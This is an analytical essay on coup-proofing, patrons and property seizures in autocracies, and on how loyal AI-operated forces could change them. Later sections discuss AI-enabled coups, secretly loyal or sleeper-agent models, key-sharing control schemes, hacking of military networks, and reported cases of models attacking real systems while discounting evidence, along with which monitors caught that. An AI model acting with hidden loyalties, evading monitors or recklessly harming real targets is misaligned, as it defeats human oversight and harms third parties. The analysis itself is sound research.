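If the services only take bribes, an owner should pay for a secure patron but not an insecure one. If they also seize firms, even an insecure patron is much better than none. Owners therefore need patrons most where the services are most dangerous, and will accept insecure ones there. Paying two patrons is safer, but at 40 a year each they would leave the owner only 20, less than he keeps with no patron.

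A patron's fall can leave his client worse off than an owner who never had a patron. The rivals who brought the patron down want to cut off his money, and the client's business is one source of it. They may also have followers of their own to reward. Fondel's loss in Azerbaijan, after the arrest of its apparent protector, fits this pattern. According to Markus, after Boris Berezovsky lost his standing with the Kremlin, it allegedly made him choose between selling cheaply to Roman Abramovich and losing everything to the state later.

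### Seizures in Russia

Senior security officers in Russia can lose their positions suddenly. In September 2026 Sergei Alpatov stepped down as head of the Economic Security Service of the FSB, the country's main domestic security agency, officially for health reasons. The authorities soon arrested the head of the FSB's Yaroslavl regional directorate and one of Alpatov's subordinates, General Alexander Kumanyaev. *The fall of the "Godfather"* (Kanev 2026) attributes the general's downfall partly to one of Putin's former bodyguards. Any business that had relied on one of these officers for protection would have had to find a new patron quickly, and its payments to the old one could have become evidence against it.

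The Interior Ministry, which runs the police, investigated the case in which Vadim Moshkovich lost his property. Moshkovich founded Rusagro, one of Russia's largest agricultural companies, and has been in detention since March 2025. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered the company nationalized. The next month the ministry announced that it had finished its investigation and that assets worth 550 billion rubles (about $7.6 billion) had passed to the state. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest seizure in the recent wave.

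The police handled the investigation, but the state received the property, so this was expropriation by the state rather than predation by the police. Moshkovich also seems to have had connections. NV's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that he met Putin at the Kremlin on the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Konstantin Strukov, a billionaire whom Putin had decorated, lost his assets in 2025.

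Seizures made up 7 percent of the value of Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2024, more than 20 percent in 2025 and 40 percent in 2026. Because of the war, the government needs money for the army, which gives it a reason to take property even from loyal owners. The law requires the state to auction confiscated property to the highest bidder, but Arnold Khachaturov, who heads a research center on Russia, told the Journal that more than 90 percent of it ends up with state corporations or Putin's longtime friends. At least some of the seizures therefore move property from one group of favored owners to another, and raising money for the budget may not be their only purpose.

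The legal method also makes ties to officials risky. Prosecutors have increasingly sued for property on the grounds of corruption, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026). If an owner got rich with an official's help, prosecutors can use the relationship that protected him as proof that he acquired his property corruptly.

Some owners now pay the state directly. NV cites reports from October 2026 that Russia's richest people, alarmed by the seizures, had "voluntarily" contributed hundreds of billions of rubles to the state budget. These owners no longer depend on a general who might be arrested, but they cannot make Putin leave their property alone in return.

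## Whether loyal AI-operated forces could replace rival guards

The problems described so far arise from relying on human soldiers. A ruler splits his army because its officers might turn on him, recruits outsiders because his own clan is too small, and pays every force because its members might be better off under someone else. An AI-operated force would consist of armed machines and few or no soldiers, with AI systems to plan and command its operations. If such a force were reliably loyal to the ruler or his small ruling faction, he might be able to stop dividing his forces.

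### The argument for a single loyal force

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest case for this possibility. It is mainly about how a few people could seize power, but its reasoning also applies to a ruler who already has it. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse or change sides, which keeps power somewhat spread out. AI systems that outperform top human experts and can also operate robots could take over all of this work. Developers could build these systems to obey the ruler from the start, whereas he has to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers.

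The ruler would not have to automate his whole army. Davidson and colleagues use examples from De Bruin's book to show that coups have succeeded with very few men because nobody else intervened, including one by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and one by ten in Ghana in 1981. A modest number of machines around the palace could have stopped either coup.

They do not expect AI systems to be loyal to leaders by default. In a democracy, they expect pressure to make military systems follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask for systems that obey him, and a war scare could rush the decision. In one of their scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. A dictator could get loyal systems more easily, since he can usually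 change the law.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it or let others do so, and because soldiers and whole units can refuse orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. Human forces tend to fail a ruler, as when Bashir's commanders in Sudan removed him after the crowds grew too large, or when Asad's guardsmen in Syria took off their uniforms. Machines have no relatives in the crowd and no careers to save under the next government. A loyal machine force could therefore protect a ruler from both coups and uprisings, while guards drawn from a small minority are usually too few to handle a nationwide revolt.

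*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also concludes that dictators could use automated soldiers and police to put down uprisings and stay in power. But it lists automated militaries among the things that could make coups more likely, since someone might hijack them. These claims are compatible, because a ruler with automated forces would face less danger from disloyal soldiers but more from anyone able to take control of the AI systems.

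### Why distrustful rulers want armed machines

The political scientist Heather Roff made a simpler version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), years before AI systems could have operated such forces. She starts from the theory that leaders survive by rewarding the supporters who keep them in office. She argues that autonomous weapons linked to surveillance systems would let a leader intimidate those supporters instead, and he would not have to pay the weapons. Roff concedes that governments would still contain people who want something in return for their support. But she replies that every system of repression so far has relied on people to carry it out, so history may be a poor guide to one that does not.

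Rulers could benefit even from machines that still need human operators. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, note that repression has often failed because large numbers of troops would not fire on their fellow citizens. With drones, the ruler has fewer people to persuade, and his most loyal men can watch them work in one building. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2015 that regimes that see people as the weak link "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". Work was guessing about America's adversaries, and Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports that he contrasted them with the American military, which relies heavily on its troops' own decisions.

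Some historical evidence suggests that better weapons help a regime resist its people. According to ScienceBlog, a study by Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender of the University of Copenhagen linked governments' access to modern weapons with a lower chance of democratization. In their view, a regime is stronger the more protesters it can kill with few resources. This evidence concerns popular movements rather than coups, and soldiers still had to use the weapons.

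Data on who acquires armed drones offer only weak evidence that rulers' distrust of their officers drives demand. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2016 that autocratic leaders were especially likely to seek armed drones. But *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop them than regimes that mix features of the two. *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) found that regime type made no significant difference to whether states pursued them between 1994 and 2010. Non-democracies became more likely to obtain them only from 2011 to 2019, after China began exporting them. Autocrats may have wanted drones earlier but had no seller, or they may have bought them for the same reasons as other governments. The data also include drones meant for use against foreign enemies and rebels, so they cannot show which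 governments wanted drones because they distrusted their own officers.

China is the most important current case. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers and the Chinese military's turn to AI both stem from his doubts about his commanders' competence. It draws on more than 145,000 articles that the army's newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. On this reading, Xi hopes machines will make up for the generals he has removed. But Chinese military publications consistently say that human commanders must keep responsibility and make the final decisions, according to the Royal Australian Air Force. Doubting a general's skill is also different from fearing a coup, because AI advice may be enough to compensate for a mediocre general, while guarding against a disloyal one requires a force he does not command.

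### What armed machines could do by late 2026

Ukraine is the best place to see how far armed forces have replaced soldiers with machines. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that machines were holding more and more of its front line by February 2026. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports more than 25,000 ground-robot missions in August, including supply runs and evacuations as well as combat.

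Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2016 that drones cannot take and hold territory, but ground robots have changed that. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a fight north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, where three aerial drones and two ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. Ukraine needed no troops to attack the squad, but human operators controlled all five machines. Noone adds that Ukraine's use of ground robots to hold and retake positions had accelerated over the previous six months.

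In a larger attack that autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026) reported the defeat in November in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, but thinks it will not matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. A ruler's army may have drones too, and could use them against machines that guard the palace.

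People still do much of the work around these attacks. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes an operation in which robots broke into enemy lines and disrupted the defenses so that infantry could follow. Robots now carry supplies, but someone has to load, charge and repair them. They do save their owners many of the costs of keeping soldiers, since they need no food, water or shelter, as a speaker in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* pointed out. Jacoby (2026), in *The Next Big Thing in the Ukraine War*, lists supply, evacuation and assault as the tasks Ukraine is handing over to ground drones, and does not include command.

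Fully autonomous weapons existed before these robots, but their tasks have been narrow. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* discusses radar-homing weapons, which nobody supervises or controls after launch. Militaries have used such technology since the 1980s. Homing in on a radar signal is easy compared with guarding a palace, which requires telling loyal soldiers from mutinous ones in the same uniform.

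In other ways, guarding a capital is easier than fighting at the front. The distances are short, there is electricity, and the ruler can put workshops next to the palace. Plotters may have only a few hundred men, and they need to win within hours. A ruler in 2026 could probably have strengthened his guard with remote-controlled machines, but he would still have needed trusted people to operate them.

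### Testing the argument function by function

The table separates the machines of 2026, with human operators, from a future force that AI systems run almost entirely.

| Feature of divided human forces | With remotely operated machines | With an AI-operated force built to obey the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a counterweight | Remains | Goes as a defense against soldiers, remains as a defense against tampering and takeover |
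| Limit on trusted men | Shrinks | Shrinks much further |
| Loyalty payment | Shrinks | Goes for soldiers, remains for people with access to the machines |
| Battlefield penalty | Mostly remains | Shrinks |

A ruler needs a counterweight because officers in a coup tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. A machine ordered to defend the ruler would keep doing so even if the plotters broadcast that they had won. One reliable force of such machines would then be enough to protect the ruler.

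A machine guard's reliability would have to come entirely from how developers built it, because, unlike a human guard, it has no position to lose if a coup succeeds. Plotters who captured it would have no reason to disband it, since it might serve them as well as it had served the old ruler. Taking it over would add to what they gained from the coup, whereas a hostile human guard is a problem for whoever wins.

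*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) uses a related point, that a regime cannot punish an AI system as it punishes an officer, to argue that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It also predicts that attempts to align such systems with the regime's values will fail. The point about punishment is sound, but a regime that can correct or replace a system might not need to punish it. The prediction about alignment is much more confident than present evidence allows. The narrower worry that a ruler cannot be sure from exercises how his machines will behave in a real coup seems better founded.

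Even a loyal AI system can be deceived. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems tend to know less than people about their situation, which makes them easier to fool. If the machines take orders from the ruler alone, plotters who capture him may be able to force him to order the machines to stand down. Human guards might recognize that he was speaking under threat, and some would fight on despite the order. Matthews found that keeping the ruler out of plotters' hands matters in ordinary coups, and it might matter even more with such machines.

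An AI system might also appear to serve the ruler while serving someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it or a foreign government. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to hide one in a prominent system, but they expect more capable systems to be harder to check. If one developer is far ahead of the rest, it may be the only organization able to inspect its own product. The ruler would then have no one else to reveal that the developer was lying, just as Iraq's leaders would have had no one else to expose Nazim Kzar in 1973 if he had run the only security service.

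For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent developers supply military AI and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. This is counterbalancing with machines instead of guards. They propose it mainly to protect democracies. A dictator would presumably reject any limit on his own command, but he might want several suppliers for his own safety.

How much a ruler gained from having several machine forces would depend on whether they had different weaknesses. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of taking over any one force and needs two of the three to take the capital. (The numbers in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.) If the forces share no weaknesses, the intruder's chance of success is about 3 percent. If half of the danger to each force comes from a flaw they all share, it is almost 6 percent. Machine forces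 with separate headquarters may still run on the same software, whereas rival human commanders differ in their friends, grudges and ambitions.

Machines would help most with the **limit on trusted men**. If a machine could do one soldier's work, one in ten of Syria's young Alawite men could reach the Northern Ireland figure of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants by running about 15 machines each. That seems possible if AI systems do most of the work. Saddam Hussein's tribe was so small that each man would have to run about 1,400 machines. That would be possible only if they needed almost no supervision.

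The operators need not all be trustworthy. A reader's comment on Roff's essay suggested that a few armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators, whose every action leaves a digital record. An infantry company is much harder to watch, because its men carry rifles and know their own streets. But if the operators walked out together, the loyalists would have to run the machines themselves.

AI could also reduce the number of officers, who are best placed to organize a coup. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, told 80,000 Hours that armies have so many layers of command mainly because of the limits of human cognition. If each leader can direct five people, a force of 10,000 soldiers needs about 2,500 leaders at all levels. If each could direct 100 machines, a force of 10,000 machines would need 101.

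A government would no longer have to make loyalty payments to soldiers it replaced with machines, but equipment would be among its new costs. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate from early 2025 that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 with mass production. A robot working around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year at the higher rate and less than $9,000 at the lower one. Few poor governments could afford many robots at the higher rate.

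The ruler would still have to pay the people who could turn the machines against him. In the earlier example, where the prize was 100 and failure cost 50, a single army needed a payment of 40. Suppose instead that four engineers each have enough access to seize power alone with a 50 percent chance of success. Each needs 25 to stay loyal, so the ruler would pay 100 in all, more than twice what the army needed. If any change to the machines required two engineers, and a pair still had a 50 percent chance, neither would need a payment, because they would share the prize if they won but each lose 50 if they failed. The ruler's saving therefore depends on how he limits access as well as on how many soldiers he dismisses.

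The **battlefield penalty** has several causes, and AI would affect them differently. According to Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, counterbalancing weakens an army by taking resources away from the regular forces and by making coordination within the military harder. A single AI-operated force would avoid both problems. The machines would not form friendships or plot together, so commanders could hold large exercises without alarming the ruler, and he could give the force his best weapons.

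The ruler would still have to choose whether to station each machine at the palace or at the front. If he bought from rival suppliers for safety, he might also bring back the coordination problem. Poor coordination between mixed equipment seems to have hurt Iran's air defense in 2025.

Fear would still distort the information that reaches the top. FPRI (2025) reports that Chinese intelligence officers are often reluctant to give leaders unfiltered assessments. An AI commander that relies on their reports would miss whatever they leave out. Its own sensors could replace some of these reports, but if the ruler punishes bad news, engineers may learn to keep it out of the system.

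A ruler could use AI to give his commanders either more freedom or less. Kevin Pollpeter, a researcher on the Chinese military quoted in Breaking Defense (2024), finds that the Chinese military's writings on information technology favor pushing authority down to the lowest levels, though he leaves open whether this will happen in practice. A ruler afraid of his officers could use the same technology to make every decision himself, but the army's performance would then be limited by his judgment and that of his AI advisers.

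### The danger while both forces exist

A ruler could not replace his army overnight, so for months or years an AI-operated guard would be one more counterweight to soldiers who were still armed. De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. The same may be true of a force of machines, but her data end in 2010 and cover only human forces.

Building AI-operated forces would probably give officers a reason to attempt a coup, as creating a militia can. A new militia takes money and standing from the officer corps but usually leaves the army in existence, while machines might make most officers unnecessary. Those officers would be in much the same position as the soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model who know that a new government will disband them next year. The ruler could promise them generous pensions, but they would soon have no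 way to make him pay. Their best chance to attempt a coup would be before the machines were ready.

One reason for doubt is that De Bruin's result varies by type of force. New presidential guards showed no significant link with coup attempts, so a few dozen machines at the palace might not provoke one. Armies may also welcome machines. Ukraine adopted ground robots to spare its soldiers, and an officer who commands them keeps his job and gains firepower. A ruler who introduced machines through the army during a war would arouse much less suspicion than one who put them under his brother's command, but the army would then control them.

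Deploying an AI-operated guard quickly would give officers less time to attempt a coup before it is ready, but it could also push them to act sooner. If the chance of an attempt is 2 percent in each month before the guard is ready, the chance is about 21 percent over a year and only 6 percent over three months. But if the shorter deadline raises the monthly chance to 8 percent, three months are about as dangerous as the full year would have been at 2 percent.

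A ruler would gain most if officers did not notice the new force until it was ready. Davidson and colleagues argue that building an army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people, but that AI systems might eventually design and manufacture weapons with hardly any human involvement. They suggest that a head of state could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard this way. That would require automated factories. Without them, a ruler would have to buy machines in the ordinary way, and many officials would notice. Finance officials would see the payments, signals officers would have to find radio frequencies for the machines, and logistics officers would see the deliveries. In a country with rival intelligence services, at least one would probably report the purchases, perhaps not only to the ruler.

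The safest time for a ruler to purge officers and buy machines to do their work might be just after a failed coup. Kyzym found that dictators divided their forces more after surviving one, when the army was presumably less able to retaliate. The ruler could also use the recent attempt as an excuse for the purge.

Until the machines were reliable, the ruler would also have to pay for enough soldiers to stop anyone who took control of the machines, and enough machines to deter the soldiers. The soldiers would know that he hoped to do without them, and the engineers and operators might worry that he would need them less too once the machines worked.

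## Who would control an AI force, and what would follow for owners

Few rulers govern alone, so it matters whom an AI force obeys. A president may share power with his brother, the interior minister, the head of intelligence and the head of the state oil company. If the force obeys only the president, the other four have nothing to protect them from him.

### A faction with one commander

Suppose power is worth 100 and the five members share it equally, so each has 20. (The numbers in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.) A member who tries to expel the others and fails loses 50. If he has to rely on human guardsmen, some of whom have friends among the other members, his chance of success may be 30 percent. The attempt is then worth −5 to him, less than his current 20, so he does not try. If he commands machines that arrest anyone he names, his chance may be 90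 percent, and the attempt is worth 85. To dissuade him, the others would have to give him 85 and divide the remaining 15 among the four of them.

A leader with human guards can never be sure that they would move against his colleagues, and this doubt protects the colleagues. Forethought adds that AI systems could do the work of a leader's closest allies, so after taking power he could get rid of the people who helped him. Anyone in the faction who foresees this has good reason to oppose a sole commander, and to do so before the AI systems are ready.

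### Shared keys and separate forces

The members could set the machines to act only when several members approve. This makes the force safer for its owners but less reliable in a coup. Suppose each of the five members holds a key, and in an emergency each has a 20 percent chance of being dead, captive or out of reach.

| Keys needed | Chance that enough members can respond | Smallest group that could turn the force on the rest |
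|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 94% | 3 |
| 4 | 74% | 4 |
| 5 | 33% | None |

If three keys are required, any three members could expel the other two and have 33 each instead of 20. Fear of the next purge might stop them. If two keys are enough once only three members remain, two of them could expel the third. A member who does not know which of the three will go has a two-in-three chance of ending up with 50 and a one-in-three chance of losing 50. Joining the first purge is therefore worth about 17 to him, less than the 20 he has now. But two brothers who trust each other would expect to be the survivors, and they would need only a third member who did not foresee the second purge.

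The faction also has to decide what the machines do while they wait for approval. If they do nothing, plotters can win by cutting the telephone lines. A standing order to defend the palace would solve that problem, but a member could then purge a colleague by staging an emergency and calling the colleague a plotter.

Or each member could keep a separate AI force. This would be counterbalancing again, with most of its drawbacks, including duplicated equipment, poor coordination in war, and commanders who want rewards for staying loyal. The fighting could also be worse, because machines that obey their own commander to the end would not go home, or join the winning side as officers often do. The risk of civil war could therefore be higher than De Bruin found with human counterweights.

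### What a supplier can refuse

Someone outside the faction may build the AI systems, and a builder can limit what its systems do. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes an unusually public example from the United States. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

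In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

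The judges disagreed about whether the law applies only to suppliers who mean harm. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority considered what the company did, not its motives. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law against saboteurs who use deception. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November.

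A ruler who fears a coup would share the majority's concern. If his guard stops because an order breaks its supplier's terms, it is as useless to him at that moment as a guard that has changed sides. He might also find it hard to drop the supplier quickly. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department had banned other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months.

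The department knew what Anthropic would not allow, but Forethought describes how a supplier could secretly gain control. In this scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the next in the same way, until one runs an army's weapons. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations.

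A ruler could try to avoid both dangers by taking over the developer. But as long as people do the work, he would depend on engineers who could leave, make mistakes on purpose, or sell what they know to a rival such as his brother.

### Intruders

Plotters who cannot persuade the faction or its supplier may try to break in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives some idea of how hard that would be. The institute, a British government body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost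 $168.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters because a ruler would have people or other AI systems on guard. The head start matters less here, since plotters inside a state, such as a signals officer or an intelligence chief, often have some access already.

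A military control network may also be harder to reach than a company's. Engineers can keep it off the public internet, although mobile machines still need some link to whoever commands them. The faction could also use the same models to find and repair flaws in its own network. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from a senior British cybersecurity official that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Yet by September 2026 software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. The test therefore shows that an intruder would need little money, but it does not show that he would succeed in breaking into a guarded military system.

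### Machines that discount the evidence

A machine force could also do serious harm without an intruder. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

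In July the company had concluded that its models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it decided that they had been reckless and their reasoning biased toward finishing the task. If the developer, with full records, needed weeks to work out how far to trust its model's account of itself, a ruler could hardly do so during a coup. Plotters might exploit the same weakness by telling an AI palace guard that the attack is an exercise.

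Some kinds of monitoring would help. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor too. Two later models also did better than Mythos 5 in a replica of one test, taking a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

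None of the models tried to coordinate with others, hide what it had done or pursue a goal beyond its task. The incidents are evidence that someone could misdirect a machine guard, but they provide much less evidence about whether such a guard would seize power for itself.

### Many soldiers and one shared fault

Soldiers make mistakes too, but they seldom all make the same one at once. Suppose plotters need 400 of the 1,000 guards in a capital, and each guard decides separately, with a 30 percent chance of obeying them. About 300 will obey, and the chance that 400 will is practically zero. Now suppose the guards are 1,000 machines that run on one AI system, which has a 30 percent chance of accepting the plotters' orders. The average number that obey is still 300, but the machines either all obey or all refuse, so the plotters have a 30 percent chance of getting the whole force.

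The comparison reverses when the guards are unreliable. If each soldier had a 60 percent chance of joining, the plotters would almost certainly get the 400 men they need, but they would have only a 60 percent chance of getting the machines. A ruler whose soldiers already despise him might reasonably prefer the machines.

Human soldiers do not decide entirely independently, since each officer in a coup tries to guess what the others will do. But these guesses take hours to spread, and a ruler who is still free can use that time to telephone his commanders. If a fault affects every machine in an AI force at once, he may not have that time.

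Copies of one AI system do not always act the same way. In one incident that Anthropic studied, all four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, but in another, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that episode, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Systems from different developers may also share weaknesses. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The evidence is limited because all the developers were testing the same sort of skill.

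### Foreign soldiers as a precedent

Rulers have long looked abroad for soldiers who have no relatives in the crowd. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator's legionnaires*, studied autocracies that enlisted foreigners in their own armed forces between 1946 and 2010. They counted a recruitment policy if it was open, lasted at least six months, brought in at least 100 people and was not limited to foreigners of the country's own ethnic group.

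They argue that such soldiers depend on the ruler for their pay and position, and lack the local following they would need to govern the country themselves. Officers planning a coup cannot count on them, and protesters expect them to shoot. In Uganda in 1974, rebel officers captured Kampala but lost, largely because Idi Amin's personal guard, commanded by a man from Zaire, and a marine regiment, commanded by a Sudanese officer, fought for him. In Bahrain in 2011, security forces recruited mostly from Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan led the crackdown on protesters.

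The autocracies in the data had a coup attempt in 6.2 percent of years. Recruiting foreign soldiers was associated with a risk 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Mass uprisings began in 3.6 percent of years, and recruitment was associated with a risk about 2.7 points lower after adjusting for other differences between countries. Without those adjustments, the difference was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. Coup attempts against rulers with foreign soldiers were also less likely to succeed, and those rulers' governments repressed protests more harshly.

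These differences are large, whereas De Bruin found no fewer coup attempts against rulers with counterweights, so whom a ruler recruits may matter more than how many forces he has. The results also challenge Greitens's view that a ruler must choose between protection from officers and protection from crowds. But they were less statistically significant in a few of the additional tests. A ruler who can bring in foreigners over his own officers' objections may also have been safer to begin with. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch ask why so few rulers recruit foreigners if it works so well. Even the most personalist rulers had only about a 1.6 percent chance of starting to do so in a given year.

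The comparison between foreign soldiers and machines is strongest for uprisings. People who stay home because they expect foreign soldiers to shoot would probably expect no more sympathy from robots.

The comparison with foreign soldiers is much weaker for coups. Machines have nothing to lose under the next ruler, whereas a foreign guardsman could lose his job and perhaps his life. A foreign officer who plots will find few followers, but an engineer who controls the machines may not need any. Foreign soldiers have also usually served beside a national army, so we cannot learn from the data what happens when outsiders replace it. Amin came close to replacing his, since non-Ugandans eventually made up three-quarters of his army, and Tanzania's army still drove him out.

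### Secure rulers and automated factories

A reliable AI force could be good for owners if it made the ruler more likely to last. In the earlier example, seizing property worth 60 cut the ruler's yearly revenue from 10 to 4, and he protected owners if he valued next year's dollar at 0.893 or more. Even with human counterweights, a new ruler facing a 32 percent yearly chance of a coup attempt valued it at 0.889, just below that threshold. If an AI force cut the success rate of coup attempts to 5 percent, he would value it at 0.935 and protect owners.

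This assumes that seizing property still ruins the ruler's revenue. That may change if AI systems run the mines, farms and factories, because the state can take over these businesses and keep the AI systems working. The next table shows what happens as the ruler keeps more of his revenue after a seizure. He values a dollar next year at 0.95 of a dollar today, which makes protecting owners worth 200 to him.

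| Yearly revenue after a seizure | Value of next year's dollar above which he protects | Seizing is worth | The ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 136 | protects |
| 6 | 0.93 | 174 | protects |
| 8 | 0.96 | 212 | seizes |
| 9 | 0.98 | 231 | seizes |

The choice changes when he can keep about 74 percent of his revenue. Above that share, greater safety from coups does not help owners, because 0.95 already applies to a ruler who is certain to keep power. Even a perfectly secure ruler would seize the factory, for the same reason that rulers nationalize oil fields.

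Economy-wide growth from AI would not change this by itself. If the value of property and both revenue figures rose tenfold, the threshold would stay the same.

Owners would be safer if they still contributed something that the ruler's own AI systems could not. The calculation holds revenue constant, but private firms may keep finding new products and customers. If revenue from protected firms grows by 1 percent a year and revenue from seized firms does not grow, protecting owners is worth 247 to the ruler, compared with 231 for seizing their firms. The prospect of growth gives him no reason to protect an owner who only collects income from a plant that AI systems manage. No economy runs this way yet, so nobody can say how many owners would be in that position.

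An AI force would also remove some of a ruler's other reasons to take property. Kabila sold Congo's diamond monopoly because he had soldiers to pay. Machines need parts and electricity, but a ruler risks less by delaying the purchase of new machines than by delaying wages. If a new dictator no longer needs the officers who put him in power, he also has no reason to prove his loyalty to them by seizing the old elite's wealth.

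People who hold government debt might fare worse than people who own firms. A ruler who never has to borrow to pay his troops in a crisis has less to lose by defaulting.

### The end of armed patrons

Armed men have preyed on owners and protected some of them, and an AI force could end both practices. In the earlier example, a firm that earned 100 a year and had no patron lost 25 to each of three security services and kept 25. If the ruler replaced the services with machines that take no bribes, and taxed the firm 50, the owner would keep 50, twice as much as before. But if the machines' sensors and records showed how much each business could afford to pay, the ruler could take almost all of that.

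Owners would also lose the protection that a partner's soldiers gave them. In the earlier example of a bank with an armed partner, the government would gain 60 by robbing the bank but lose 75 on average from the partner's rebellion. If an AI force cut the rebellion's chance of success from 30 percent to 2 percent, the government's expected loss would fall to 5.

The unarmed allies that Markus recommends might not make up for this loss. Workers can do little to protect the owner of a plant that hardly employs anyone. Foreign partners might keep more of their influence, at least where the ruler still needs their markets or chips.

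### Owners inside and outside the faction

How safe an owner is would then depend on who commands the machines and on whether he belongs to the faction himself.

| Command of the AI force | Owner inside the faction | Owner outside it |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | Keeps his property while the commander allows it | Pays one taker and has nobody else to turn to |
| Several members must approve | Can help block a move against himself | May lose his property if the members agree to share it |
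| Each member has a separate force | Has his own machines to protect him until the members fight | Needs a member as patron, and may lose everything in a war |

Insiders would lose the most under a sole commander. If his machines cannot desert him, he does not need to let his supporters grow rich, and he would gain much more by seizing a general's oil company than a shopkeeper's stock. Outsiders' property was never protected by a ruler's need for their support. They might even gain if the commander stopped bribing his supporters and still needed outsiders' taxes.

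Joint authorization helps insiders most, since each can refuse to turn his key. Its effect on outsiders depends on how safe the members feel from one another. A member who thinks he has a 10 percent chance of losing his place each year values next year's dollar at about 0.855. He would vote to seize outsiders' property even if revenue fell to 4 afterwards, because he may not be there to share the taxes. If the keys make his place secure, he values next year's dollar at 0.95 and would vote to protect outsiders' property.

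If each member of the faction controlled a separate AI force, owners would again have patrons, who would be faction members instead of generals. Each member might also seize a firm because another member could take it first.

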